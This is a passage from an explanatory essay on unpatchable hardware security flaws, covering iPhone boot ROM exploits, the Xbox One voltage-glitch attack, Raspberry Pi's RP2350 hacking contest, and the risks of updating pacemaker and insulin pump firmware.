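An attacker needs physical access to the device to use either exploit. axi0mX said that nobody could run checkm8 remotely, even in combination with other exploits, according to an interview summary in Schneier on Security's *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking*. The attacker has to put the phone into rescue mode and connect a cable. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) explains that usbliter8 also needs a small programmable board, because an ordinary computer's USB controller will not send the badly formed packets the attack uses. Hobbyists can easily buy such boards, so this requirement is mostly an inconvenience.

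An attacker must have the phone in hand, so these flaws can't be used to attack millions of phones at once. That limit matters because so many devices are affected. Zeus News, which carries text from the same interview, put the number vulnerable to checkm8 in the hundreds of millions. But the limit offers little protection against a thief, an abusive partner or an official who takes a phone at a border. These may be the attackers who matter most to journalists and activists, which explains why Trail of Bits singled them out.

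Restarting the device removes the attacker's control. Hatleback and colleagues write that a restart undoes any software changes made through checkm8. Press accounts disagreed about whether usbliter8 survives a restart. Paradigm Shift, in its own project description (copied in codeKK's *usbliter8*), describes the exploit as "tethered", meaning the attacker has to connect the phone and run the exploit again each time the phone starts.

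So someone who gets a phone back after a search can remove this kind of tampering by restarting it. But Trail of Bits warned that nobody can detect the use of checkm8 itself, only the side effects of what an attacker did with it, so a cautious owner should restart any phone that has been out of sight. Restarting doesn't help if the attacker has already copied data or if a thief keeps the phone.

### The Secure Enclave and seized phones

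Apple had built the most valuable limit before either flaw became public. In 2013 Trail of Bits used the previous boot ROM exploit to access an iPhone's data by trying one passcode after another. Apple has since moved the encryption keys for user data into the Secure Enclave, a separate processor with its own software, so an attacker who controls the main processor still has to go through the Enclave. It makes users wait after wrong guesses and keeps a count that an attacker cannot easily reset.

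Hatleback and colleagues concluded that someone using checkm8 could not reach data protected by the Enclave without the owner's passcode or fingerprint. Apple had also planned for attempts to break in through debugging mode. When someone switches the main processor into that mode, the Enclave changes a key that it combines with the passcode, which makes the data on the phone permanently unreadable.

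Trail of Bits noted that Apple planned the Enclave with an attacker who had another boot ROM exploit in mind. The Enclave is an unusually good compensating control because Apple recognized that the root of trust might fail and put the most sensitive secrets where a failure would not expose them. Cisco had to design and distribute its protection after the Tegra flaw became known, whereas most iPhone owners already had the Enclave.

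Apple introduced the Enclave with the A7 chip in 2013, so the iPhone 4S, 5 and 5c have no such protection against checkm8. Even on newer phones, some files cannot depend on the passcode, because the phone has to start and receive calls before its owner unlocks it. If someone finds a way round the delays between guesses, the protection of the remaining files depends on the strength of the passcode. Six digits allow a million combinations, while six characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion. Trail of Bits therefore recommended a passcode with letters, whatever phone the reader owned.

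These limits determine how useful a boot ROM exploit is to police. An examiner who has the passcode can start the phone with modified software and copy far more data than is normally accessible. Without the passcode, the examiner gets much less. Trail of Bits thought it quite possible that Cellebrite, which supplies phone-extraction tools, had already been using the checkm8 flaw, but wrote that the firm would need "another trick or exploit" to defeat the Enclave.

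Paradigm Shift likewise described usbliter8 as a way to take over the start-up of the application processor, the chip's main processor. This alone does not give an attacker the keys in the Enclave. Elcomsoft, which sells software for extracting data from phones, still considered it valuable enough to start adding it to its products immediately.

Checkm8 also affects many Intel Macs from about 2018 to 2020. Their T2 security chip is closely related to the A10 and has the same flaw in its boot ROM. The T2 checks the Mac's start-up software and manages the keys for its internal disk. Someone with physical access to the Mac can run their own code on the T2 but still needs the owner's password to read a disk protected by FileVault, Apple's optional disk encryption.

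The risk is higher if the owner gets the Mac back and keeps using it. On laptops the T2 handles the keyboard, so altered software on the chip could record the password as the owner types it. Restarting a Mac is a less dependable remedy than restarting an iPhone, because the T2 can keep running while the rest of the computer restarts.

### A flaw that was already in use

Three weeks after Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, the Canadian company Magnet Forensics sued Paradigm Shift. Magnet claimed that it already had a tool based on the same flaw and that its customers had been using the tool to get into iPhones. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that both firms develop hacking tools for government customers such as police. These tools rely on zero-days, flaws that the product's maker does not yet know about.

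Magnet filed the suit on 7 July in a federal court in Georgia. It centres on the engineer Mario Del Gaudio. 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026) quotes Magnet's complaint, which alleges that he worked for the company on substantially the same exploit from November 2023 to November 2024 and later became affiliated with Paradigm Shift. Magnet alleges that publishing the exploit gave away its trade secrets.

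These are one side's allegations, and Magnet has a commercial interest in showing that the two exploits match. If the allegations are true, at least one company knew about the flaw by late 2024 and did not tell Apple. Phone owners had no warning for roughly a year and a half, while Magnet had a product to sell. Magnet says it works with more than 6,000 public and private customers in 100 countries.

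Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple and might allow it to fix the flaw, which would make the tool less valuable. Apple cannot correct the boot ROM in the chips, but it can try to make the software that starts afterward less useful to an intruder. Magnet evidently thought such measures might work well enough to hurt its business. That is indirect evidence that a maker should keep working on a product after learning that it cannot remove the flaw.

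Paradigm Shift gave a different account of how Apple found out. According to 9to5Mac, it said it had coordinated the disclosure with Apple's product security team, so Apple presumably knew before 18 June. On either account, the disclosure helped Apple and warned owners. Paradigm Shift also published working code, which wasn't needed to do either. It wanted to show that even recent boot ROMs can contain subtle hardware flaws, and a working exploit is hard to dispute.

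Paradigm Shift's code offered only a few functions and did not work with many existing tools. On 15 July, less than four weeks after the original release, Elcomsoft published a modified version for the A12 that removed several of these limitations. Elcomsoft said it hoped others would adopt its version as the standard, so that programmers would not have to support several incompatible ones.

Meanwhile, Magnet was trying to get Paradigm Shift's original research taken down. The research was still online when The Star's report appeared on 20 July, but Paradigm Shift had removed its post by 24 July, according to MacRumors' *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026). Three days later, Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge had ordered the exploit offline.

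The exploit had been public for about five weeks by then. Anyone could have saved a copy, and Elcomsoft had already released its own version.

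## Testing before the chip is made: the Xbox One and the RP2350

The mistakes in the Switch and iPhone chips were there before the chips left the factory, so better verification before release, through testing, review or proof, might have caught them. Microsoft put great effort into such verification for the Xbox One, which it launched in 2013. The console's boot ROM has no publicly known coding mistake, yet in March 2026 a researcher showed that he could break it by disturbing the chip's power supply. In 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, offered outsiders money to break the boot security of its new RP2350 chip. Several succeeded, and the company corrected most of the flaws they found, but only in chips it had not yet made.

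### Planning for a hostile owner

Tony Chen worked on Xbox security from 2011 and helped design the Xbox One with the chip company AMD, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. Chen (2019) explained the design publicly in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, starting from the fact that hackers had modified every earlier console to play pirated games.

*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (3mdeb, 2019), one attendee's notes, summarizes his reasoning. PC security protects the owner from strangers, but on a console the likely attacker is the owner, who may want to cheat online or play games without paying. Console makers sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so widespread piracy could ruin them. The owner also has the console at home, and can open it and attach equipment to any part of it.

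Microsoft therefore trusted only the main chip. The chip's features were so small, at 28 nanometres, that altering them would cost more than it was worth. An owner could replace any other part with a device that imitated it, so Microsoft's designers assumed that data from the disc drive, the hard drive and even the working memory might be false. Designers of most computers assume that the processor will read back from memory what it wrote there. The Xbox One decrypted a game inside the chip, then encrypted it again with a different key before putting it in memory.

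3mdeb reports that the designers wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. At that price, a rational pirate would buy the games. The designers did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip manufacturers use to examine their own products. Chen acknowledged that such attackers could succeed, and described a group that had bought several consoles and scraped away the chip layer by layer to learn where to cut.

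A limit like this is sensible, because no maker can afford to defend a games console against every laboratory in the world. But a cost of $600 only deters someone who wants to break into a console for their own use. It doesn't deter someone who enjoys the problem, spends far more than that and then shares the method with everyone else.

### A boot ROM with very little to do

The Xbox One's boot ROM runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives the size of the boot ROM's code as about 19 kilobytes. The code turns on the memory, sets up internal barriers, then checks the next program and loads it. Microsoft wrote this code itself instead of taking it from a supplier, according to mike_hearn, who summarised the 2026 talk on the forum Hacker News.

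Microsoft could update everything that ran after the boot ROM, and its servers could check whether a console had installed the update before letting it play online. According to the talk abstract in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the designers treated these later layers as disposable. Each had its own protection, and the keys changed between versions, so someone who broke one version could not necessarily decrypt the next. The boot ROM was the only critical code that Microsoft could not update, and keeping it small left fewer places for a permanent mistake.

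The designers also limited what an intruder could gain at each stage of start-up. Each key was available only during the stage that needed it, and then the chip made it inaccessible. As on the Switch, an attacker who got in before the boot ROM finished could still reach the boot ROM's keys.

Microsoft knew from experience that correct code might not be enough to protect a console. Hackers had broken its previous console, the Xbox 360, by glitching, which means briefly disturbing a chip's electrical signals so that it makes an error. The processor might, for example, skip the instruction that rejects a forged program. The attacker can't choose the error but can keep trying until a useful one occurs.

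The Xbox One's boot ROM contained defences against faults in the console's own processor. It paused for random lengths of time, which made it hard for an attacker to disrupt a particular instruction. It recorded each step it completed and stopped if one was missing, which could only happen if the processor malfunctioned. It ran some of its code in compartments that could access only part of the memory. Microsoft also switched off the status signals that engineers normally use to follow a chip as it starts.

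### Two faults in one start-up

Markus Gaasedelen presented his attack, Bliss, at the RE//verse security conference. He disturbed the chip's voltage at two moments during a single start-up. One disturbance kept the processor from turning on the barriers between compartments. The other came while the boot ROM was copying in the next program, and it made the processor run data he had supplied. He needed both because the barriers would otherwise have confined whatever he managed to run.

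He then controlled the security processor before it had checked any signatures or made its keys inaccessible. He could decrypt every later stage of the start-up software and replace it with his own. He calls the result "a god mode hardware hack that cannot be patched" in Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026).

The attack took a lot of work. Before anyone could study the boot ROM's code, someone had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and turn the pictures into bits. mike_hearn writes that the code, once readable, contained no bugs at all. Nobody can establish that just by reading the code, but Gaasedelen did not need a bug in it. He built his own instruments to infer what the processor was doing from faint outside signs such as its power use. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog post with many details that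 other accounts lack, he started in early 2024, about two years before the talk.

Semiconductor Engineering reports that each disturbance worked about 1 per cent of the time, so both worked in the same attempt about once in 10,000 tries. Finding the right settings took millions of further attempts.

Even at odds of one in 10,000, the attack is practical because a failed attempt only restarts the console, and a machine can restart it all day. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in about 46,000. According to The CyberSec Guru, success usually takes minutes. Unlike the iPhone, which counts wrong passcodes, the Xbox One's boot ROM apparently had no way to tell that someone had already disturbed it thousands of times.

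Repeating the attack is much cheaper than discovering it was. Pure Xbox stresses that the procedure is difficult and needs several hardware changes, which will put off nearly every owner. But mike_hearn thought someone could build it into a modchip, a small add-on board that would repeat the attack every time the console starts. The parts would probably cost far less than $600. The attack may therefore have cost more than Microsoft's price limit to discover but less than that to repeat.

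By then the failure mattered less. TechSpot judged the practical threat to Microsoft limited because newer consoles had largely replaced the 2013 model. Microsoft can also still recognise a 2013 console when it connects to the online service, and could treat it with more suspicion than other models. According to KitGuru's *After 12 years, the Xbox One has been hacked*, Gaasedelen was interested in repair and preservation, and hoped to keep old consoles from becoming electronic waste.

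It is hard to know how much of the twelve years to credit to the design. Microsoft let owners run their own software in an official developer mode, and most of the console's games were also available on PC, so hobbyists and pirates had less to gain from breaking it than from breaking a Switch. Some hobbyists think this explains the long wait, while others reply that the people who broke the Xbox 360 badly wanted to break its successor and couldn't. The obstacles Gaasedelen describes support the second view. Still, if few people were attacking the Xbox One, its survival is weak evidence that the design was strong.

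### Why later models are unaffected

Gaasedelen said that Bliss works only on the original 2013 model. Microsoft added defences in later hardware revisions. *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists "glitch protection for physical hardware attacks" among the features of the Xbox One X. A circuit of this kind detects the sudden change in voltage that Bliss relies on and stops the chip. The CyberSec Guru writes that Microsoft had turned on such circuits by the end of 2014 and that later models also divide the start-up work between two processors.

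Microsoft seems to have anticipated this weakness within about a year of the Xbox One's launch, more than a decade before anyone publicly demonstrated an attack.

"Unaffected" here means that nobody has shown an attack on the later models. The CyberSec Guru adds that Gaasedelen suspects the monitors could be glitched too, though he had no plans to try. His reasoning is that the chip has to act on the monitors' warning, and a fault might make it skip that step as well.

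### What a proof can and cannot establish

Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must or must never do. The proof covers every input that the specification allows.

One useful specification for a boot ROM is that the program never writes outside the space set aside for the data. The Switch's boot ROM didn't meet this specification. An attempt to prove that it did would have failed at the missing limit and led the engineers to the mistake while they could still correct it.

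Cook and colleagues (2018) describe a proof of this type in *Model Checking Boot Code from AWS Data Centers*. They proved that the initial boot code in Amazon's cloud data centres is memory-safe, which means roughly that it never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. They used a tool that analyses C programs automatically, but they had to extend it first because boot code deals directly with hardware in ways that ordinary programs do not.

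Proving that code is memory-safe rules out a large class of mistakes, including the overflow in the Switch. It doesn't establish that the code checks the right signature, or any signature, unless engineers also specify and prove that. A proof also depends on assumptions about the surrounding hardware. If engineers had proved Apple's boot code safe assuming that the USB controller calculated its addresses correctly, they would have missed usbliter8.

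Voltage attacks undermine a more basic assumption of proofs about code, which is that the processor carries out every instruction. When a dip in voltage makes the processor skip one, the proof is still correct, but the chip is no longer running the program it describes. So even a complete proof of the Xbox One's boot ROM would not have ruled out Bliss.

Engineers can include faults in the specification, for instance by trying to prove that the program stays safe if the processor skips any single instruction. That proof would not have covered Bliss either, because Bliss used two faults, and allowing for every pair of faults makes the task far larger.

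Adding a second processor may work better. Two identical cores can run the same program side by side and halt if their results differ, as they usually would after a random fault in one core. According to a reply to mike_hearn, Nintendo's Switch 2 uses such pairs for its start-up and security processors. Another reader asked whether an attacker could glitch both cores, which someone would have to test on a real chip.

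### Raspberry Pi's prize

The RP2350 is a microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip for use in other products. One costs little more than a dollar. It has a boot ROM that checks signatures, a fuse memory for keys and settings, and circuits meant to detect glitches. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) dates its release to August 2024.

Raspberry Pi opened its contest on 8 August 2024. Under the rules in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge at DEF CON 2024* (2024), entrants had to get past the signature check and read a secret from the fuse memory. The contest used the A2 revision, the version of the chip that the company was launching, so any flaws the entrants found would already be in customers' hands. The contest was therefore not pre-release verification in the strict sense.

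Raspberry Pi first offered $10,000 to anyone who could break the RP2350's security within a month. Hackaday's *Can You Hack The RP2350?* (2024) gave the closing date as 7 September. Nobody claimed the money, so the company doubled the prize and moved the deadline to 31 December, and then received four valid entries. The rules provided for only one prize, but Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the company paid all four winners $20,000 each. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had separately hired to evaluate the chip, found another weakness.

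If the company had ended the contest in September, it might reasonably have concluded that the chip was sound. Marius Muench, one of the winners, called his entry a "multi-month project" with many dead ends. A month was evidently too short to test a chip like this, regardless of the prize.

All five results required physical access to the chip. In July 2025 Raspberry Pi released a corrected revision, the A4, which dealt with four of them.

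| Found by | Weakness | In the A4 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Loss of power while the chip read its security settings could leave it with the wrong ones | Fixed |
| Marius Muench | A voltage fault could turn an ordinary restart into one reserved for trusted software | Fixed |
| Kévin Courdesses | A laser pulse could make the signature check examine the wrong data | Fixed |
| IOActive | An ion beam could reveal bits in the fuse memory, two at a time | Not fixed |
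| Hextree | Electromagnetic pulses could leave part of the fuse memory unlocked | Fixed |

Muench's entry shows how narrow a defence can be. Raspberry Pi had added fault protection to the code that accepts a restart command, but the code that carried out the command did not check what it received. The danger also depended on the order in which the compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions, happened to place two instructions. Someone reviewing only the source code could not have seen that order.

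Raspberry Pi admitted that it had overestimated how well its glitch detectors worked, how hard it is to cause several faults reliably when the timing varies, and how much a laser attack costs. The Xbox One's designers had also relied on uncertain timing, and a year later Gaasedelen got past it with two faults.

### What the corrected chip could reach

Raspberry Pi made the A4 by changing only some of the layers of wiring that connect the chip's components. Even the boot ROM can be rewritten this way before manufacture. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* says the new boot ROM corrects the three flaws found in the old one and adds further defences against faults. Changes to the circuits around the fuse memory deal with Cullen's attack.

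Unlike the other attacks, IOActive's reads the stored bits directly. Raspberry Pi buys this memory as a ready-made design, and IOActive believes the method would work on other memories of the same type. As a compensating control, Raspberry Pi advises customers to scramble each secret and spread it over many more bits, so that reading bits in pairs reveals nothing useful.

Raspberry Pi stopped making the A2 and withdrew unsold chips from distributors. It had better reasons than Apple to pay for new masks, since its chip was new and would probably stay on sale for years. The A4 also fixed an electrical fault, unrelated to security, that had annoyed many customers, so the company might well have needed a new revision anyway.

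But Raspberry Pi had already sold more than half a million of its own boards with the RP2350, and other firms had built the chip into their products. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 now available to buy* announced general sales of the bare chip on St Patrick's Day 2025, after the contest results were public and four months before the correction. Some customers must have designed products around a chip with known flaws, though they could at least find out what the flaws were. Switching off certain features protects an A2 against the attacks by Muench and Hextree, but the setting that stops Hextree's attack also prevents firmware updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no such remedy for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack.

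A reader asked whether the contest simply advertised ways to attack the chip. Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's co-founder, agreed that it did, and said that the best policy might change as the number of vulnerable devices grew. But he rejected pretending to customers that all was well when attackers already knew otherwise. This is a good argument for holding the contest early, and an even better one for holding it before launch, when no customers have the chip yet. A maker could give sample chips to outside teams under a confidentiality agreement and delay mass production until they had reported. The maker would lose several months of sales, since, judging by this contest, one month would not have been enough.

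The company started a second contest alongside the A4, offering $20,000 for a practical attack on the code that decrypts software as the chip starts. After almost six months, nobody had won. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* announced that the company was removing one of the code's main defences to make the task easier and extending the deadline to 31 October 2026. This is a clever way to learn more from a contest nobody has won, because an attack on the weakened version would show how well the remaining defences worked. One reader suggested that nobody had won because the prize was too small to attract people with the necessary skill.

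### Four testers and two hundred attackers

A maker can hire only a few teams to examine a product, while anyone who buys it can attack it. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has one flaw and that each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. Each team then has a 95 per cent chance of missing the flaw, so the chance that all *n* teams miss it is 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that four teams all miss the flaw is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. For two hundred teams it is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. A maker that hired four competent teams would therefore probably not learn of the flaw before putting the chip on sale, and someone would almost certainly find it once two hundred teams had looked. The maker would need 45 teams for a 90 per cent chance of finding the flaw first. The same calculation applies to the few outside groups that test an AI model before its developer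 publishes the weights.

Hiring a fifth or sixth team barely lowers the chance that every team misses the flaw, but making each team more effective lowers it substantially. If access to the source code, the design documents and a chip with its status signals switched on raised each team's chance of finding the flaw to 30 per cent, four teams would all miss it only 24 per cent of the time. Gaasedelen spent much of his effort working out what the processor was doing, which Microsoft could have shown its own testers from the start.

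The calculation assumes that the teams are independent, but real teams read the same papers, buy similar equipment and tend to try the same methods first, so when one team misses a flaw the others are more likely to miss it too. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be one that each team has a 10 per cent chance of finding or one that no current method can reveal. The average chance per team is still 5 per cent, but two hundred teams would now all miss the flaw about half the time, because extra teams don't help if none of them has a method that works. The maker might take the lack of findings as proof of safety until someone invented a better method, which would raise every team's chance at once.

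The attempts also stop being independent once someone publishes the flaw. Other attackers no longer have to find it themselves, so one success among the two hundred may be enough for all of them.

The RP2350 results do not include the number of teams that tried and failed, so we cannot use them to replace the 5 per cent with a real figure, but they give some indication of how many flaws a chip may have. Several teams found the same mistake in the Switch, whereas the four winners and Hextree each found a different one in the RP2350. If searchers keep finding the same flaw, there may be few others within their reach, but if each finds a different one, more probably remain. When Raspberry Pi released the A4, it said that people might find further vulnerabilities over time and that it had no current plans for another revision.

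## Pacemakers and insulin pumps

A flaw in a games console mostly costs its maker money, but an attack on a pacemaker or an insulin pump could injure or kill the patient. A failed repair to a pacemaker could do the same. In August 2017 Abbott released new firmware for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, and a clinician had to install it in person. In June 2019 Medtronic recalled two older lines of insulin pump that it could not adequately update. US officials rated the worst flaw in each device about equally severe, and knew of no patient harmed by an attack on either. Yet the FDA told patients to replace the pumps and advised against replacing the pacemakers.

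### A short seller's warning

St. Jude Medical, which Abbott bought in January 2017, made the pacemakers. The security company MedSec examined St. Jude's heart devices and took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm. Star Tribune's *Abbott Labs rolls out patch for St. Jude-made pacemakers* (2017) reports that Muddy Waters shorted St. Jude's stock, a bet that pays off if the share price falls, and announced that the devices had serious weaknesses. This was in August 2016, a year before the pacemaker update was ready.

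MedSec claimed that St. Jude was "by far the least secure" of the four largest makers of such implants in the United States, according to HMP Global Learning Network. St. Jude called the report "false and misleading" and said its purpose was financial gain. It sued both firms in September.

The flaws were real, although St. Jude had a point about the motive. The FDA confirmed in January 2017 that someone could change an implant's commands using an altered home transmitter, the bedside unit that relays data from the implant to the doctor. Abbott later settled with Muddy Waters, according to Citeline's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*. The government's notice about the pacemakers credited MedSec with finding the flaws.

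A short seller earns more when the news sounds worse, so patients had good reason to wonder how much of the alarm was exaggerated. Temkin, by contrast, had warned Nvidia privately and refused a reward. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) describes a similarly cooperative case involving an insulin pump. The researcher Jay Radcliffe found a flaw in Johnson & Johnson's Animas pump, and he and the company worked out together what to do and what to tell patients. The company had recently drafted a policy inviting reports of flaws, which made his decision easier.

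### What the pacemakers failed to check

The government's technical notice, CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), describes three weaknesses. The most serious, which CISA scored at 7.5 out of 10, let an attacker bypass the check that a radio command came from an authorised device. The pacemakers also did not limit how many radio signals could wake them, and each signal used some of the battery. Two of the product families transmitted patient information without encryption.

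To exploit the pacemaker flaws, an attacker had to be highly skilled and near the patient. Researchers had demonstrated an attack publicly, but nobody had published working code, so the flaws were much harder for a stranger to use than the Switch's.

The new firmware requires any device that contacts the pacemaker to prove it is authorised. It also limits wake-up signals and the commands the pacemaker will accept by radio. Abbott installed it in every pacemaker it made from 28 August 2017.

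### Three minutes in backup mode

To update a pacemaker, a clinician holds a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes. During the update, the pacemaker runs in a backup mode, pacing at 67 beats per minute regardless of the patient's usual settings. It should return to those settings afterwards.

CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, which reproduces the FDA's notice, gives the rates at which St. Jude's earlier firmware updates went wrong. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 US pacemakers.

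| Malfunction | Earlier rate | Expected among 465,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, so the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Loss of the patient's settings | 0.023% | About 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | About 14 |

A complete loss of function is most dangerous for patients who depend on pacing, because their hearts may not beat adequately without it. The FDA suggested updating these patients' pacemakers where staff could readily provide temporary pacing and a new pacemaker. It told clinicians to print or save every patient's settings before the update and check them afterwards. CSANZ's *Software upgrade info* (2017), an advisory for the 20,000 to 30,000 devices in Australia and New Zealand, added that some patients should lie down during the update because backup pacing might cause symptoms.

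Neither the FDA nor Abbott recommended removing a pacemaker as a precaution. Replacing one requires surgery, and the update offered most of the benefit without it.

### Doctors who advised against the update

Several hospitals decided that even the update was too risky. In Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, Bruce Lerman, chief of cardiology at NewYork-Presbyterian/Weill Cornell, said that the benefit did not necessarily outweigh the risk. Hartford Hospital in Connecticut was not recommending it either. John Mandrola, a heart specialist in Louisville, said he would discuss it only with patients who asked. The University of Kansas Health System quotes one of its doctors as saying that the risk of creating a new pacing problem was "far greater than the risk of a security breach".

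Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA disagreed. She called the risk from the flaws "unacceptable" and cautioned doctors against assuming that hacking was too unlikely to matter. But she acknowledged that the agency couldn't require patients to have the update.

The disagreement is partly about the probability of an attack, which nobody knew. If we assume that an attack and a complete loss of function would harm a patient equally, and ignore milder malfunctions, the update is worth having only if the attack it prevents had more than a 0.003 per cent chance (about 1 in 33,000) of happening over the device's remaining life. Steven Zweibel of Hartford Hospital spoke of "a one-in-a-billion chance" of hacking. If he was right, the update was about 30,000 times as dangerous as leaving the flaw alone.

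The record gave Zweibel some support, though he was presumably not offering a calculation. If attacks struck patients independently and at a steady rate, then finding none among 465,000 patients would mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate was below about 1 in 155,000 over the period observed, well under the break-even figure.

I would not give this much weight, because attackers do not behave like random faults. Someone who developed a working method could use it on many patients, and might have started only after Muddy Waters drew attention to the devices. An attack might also have gone unnoticed. Woods and colleagues point out that most medical devices lack activity logs, so manufacturers may not know about some of the harm their products have done.

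Doctors and regulators are also responsible for different things. If a patient collapses during an update, the doctor has caused the harm and knows the patient. The FDA has to consider all 465,000 people, including the possibility that one attacker might harm many of them.

Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, asked 2,666 people in the United States to imagine that they needed a pacemaker and to choose between a connected model with better care and an unconnected one with better security. Participants' trust in their own physicians strongly influenced the choice, but whether the risk information came from a clinician, the FDA or the manufacturer made no detectable difference. When the researchers then announced a newly discovered flaw, most participants kept their first choice. More detailed warnings made participants more confident in the device's security. An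 imagined pacemaker is a poor substitute for a real one, but if real patients react the same way, doctors who kept quiet to avoid alarming them may have misjudged them.

### Where the 25 per cent figure comes from

Woods and colleagues write that 25 per cent of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. Their source is a 2018 article in *Circulation* by Saxon, Varma and colleagues, who studied what influenced the decision to update and published a larger account in 2020.

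Qian, Channels and colleagues summarise the later study in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*. That study also covered defibrillators, implants that can shock a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm. Only 24 per cent of active devices had the new firmware. Worldwide, 9 of 220,500 pacemakers and 8 of 196,800 defibrillators became stuck in backup mode and had to be removed, or about 1 in 24,500 for either type. The FDA's notice had put the risk of complete loss of function at 1 in 33,000, which was fairly close, although a device stuck in backup mode has not completely lost function. The absence of failures in the first study is not surprising, because researchers would need to follow tens of thousands of updates to expect even one.

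Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) also counted milder problems. Of about 406,000 updates worldwide, roughly 130 (0.032 per cent) led to a complication of any kind, usually discomfort from the backup pacing. Abbott's rate for major harm, such as fainting, works out to about one patient.

One uptake figure is the share of patients who accepted the update at their next visit, and the other is the share of all active devices that had it after about two years. If a quarter of the remaining patients had accepted at each visit, 68 per cent would have had the update after four visits. The later figure was still about a quarter, so most patients who did not get the update at the first opportunity seem never to have got it. This inference is rough because the later figure includes defibrillators and devices in other countries.

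The clinic equipment may have contributed. According to Abbott's instructions, the programmer, the machine clinicians use to adjust an implant, shows an alert on its summary screen when an update is available. Clinicians who have previously declined the update are told to find it on a different screen, and a busy doctor might well not look there.

Patients who depended on their pacemakers had a sound reason to refuse the update, because they had the most to lose if it failed. Saxon and colleagues found that these patients were less likely to get it, and thought that deferring it was justifiable because nobody had reported an attack. But these patients also had the most to lose from a successful attack.

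Uptake was low even though patients could be found, since heart implants have serial numbers and their owners go for regular check-ups. *Class 2 Device Recall Accent family of pacemakers* (2018), the FDA's entry for one group of 101 pacemakers, lists the serial numbers, and Abbott sent letters to US doctors and hospitals by overnight delivery. The FDA closed that entry in July 2020. If uptake in this group was close to the overall figure, most of those pacemakers still had the old firmware. Developers of open-weight models have no such list of users, so they can hardly expect a larger share to switch to a safer version.

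### The risk of leaving the old firmware in place

In April 2018 Abbott released a similar update for its defibrillators, and this time the FDA was firmer, recommending it for all eligible patients (American Hospital Association, 2018). One likely reason is that, besides improving security, the update also added a battery warning. Some of these defibrillators could suddenly lose their battery charge and fail to deliver a life-saving shock, and the new firmware made them vibrate to alert the patient.

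The procedure was also riskier in one respect, because a defibrillator can't deliver a shock while its firmware is changing. Abbott's programming device therefore doesn't install the update if the patient's heart is beating dangerously fast. A few models had a separate hardware fault that could leave them stuck in backup mode, and Abbott planned new software for the programming device to detect the fault before an update.

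By 2019, Abbott said that it and the FDA recommended the update for every eligible patient with a pacemaker or defibrillator. Qian and colleagues describe a case that gives a reason almost nobody had considered in 2017. A 56-year-old woman was sitting on her couch when her defibrillator shocked her, then shocked her again two hours later. Her heart was probably beating fast but not dangerously.

Her implant had the old firmware, but her home transmitter had new software. St. Jude had patched the transmitters over their network connection in January 2017, and Qian and colleagues believe nearly all those in active use received the patch. Her transmitter had connected and disconnected several times in a short period. The old firmware was designed to treat this as a possible attack and switch to backup mode, which set a lower threshold for a dangerous heart rate than her doctors had chosen.

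The new firmware tolerates more of these interruptions. If it still detects a possible attack, it turns off the radio until a clinician has examined the device, without changing the patient's treatment.

Such resets happened in 0.30 per cent of roughly 83,000 defibrillators that Abbott followed through home transmitters, always in devices without the update. Abbott put the complication rate of the defibrillator update at 0.011 per cent. For these models, the old firmware seems to have caused trouble much more often than the update did, although a reset does not necessarily hurt anyone, and one of the paper's authors worked for Abbott, which wanted doctors to install the update. Doctors who advised waiting had assumed that a device without the update would go on working as before, but the equipment around it had changed. After this case, the clinic called in its remaining patients, and 61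 had the update without any adverse reaction.

### Insulin pumps without an update

An insulin pump is a small device worn outside the body that delivers insulin through a thin tube, replacing regular injections. MedTech Dive (2019) reports that Medtronic obtained US clearance in 1999 for the MiniMed 508, with "limited remote programming by radio frequency". That was more than twenty years before US law required makers of connected medical devices to plan for security updates. The later Paradigm pumps also used radio to communicate with glucose meters, sensors and a USB device for downloading data.

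The pumps did not adequately check who was sending them commands. Someone nearby with the right skill and equipment could have changed the settings to deliver too much insulin, causing dangerously low blood sugar, or to stop delivery, which can cause a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. The US Department of Homeland Security scored the weakness 7.1 out of 10.

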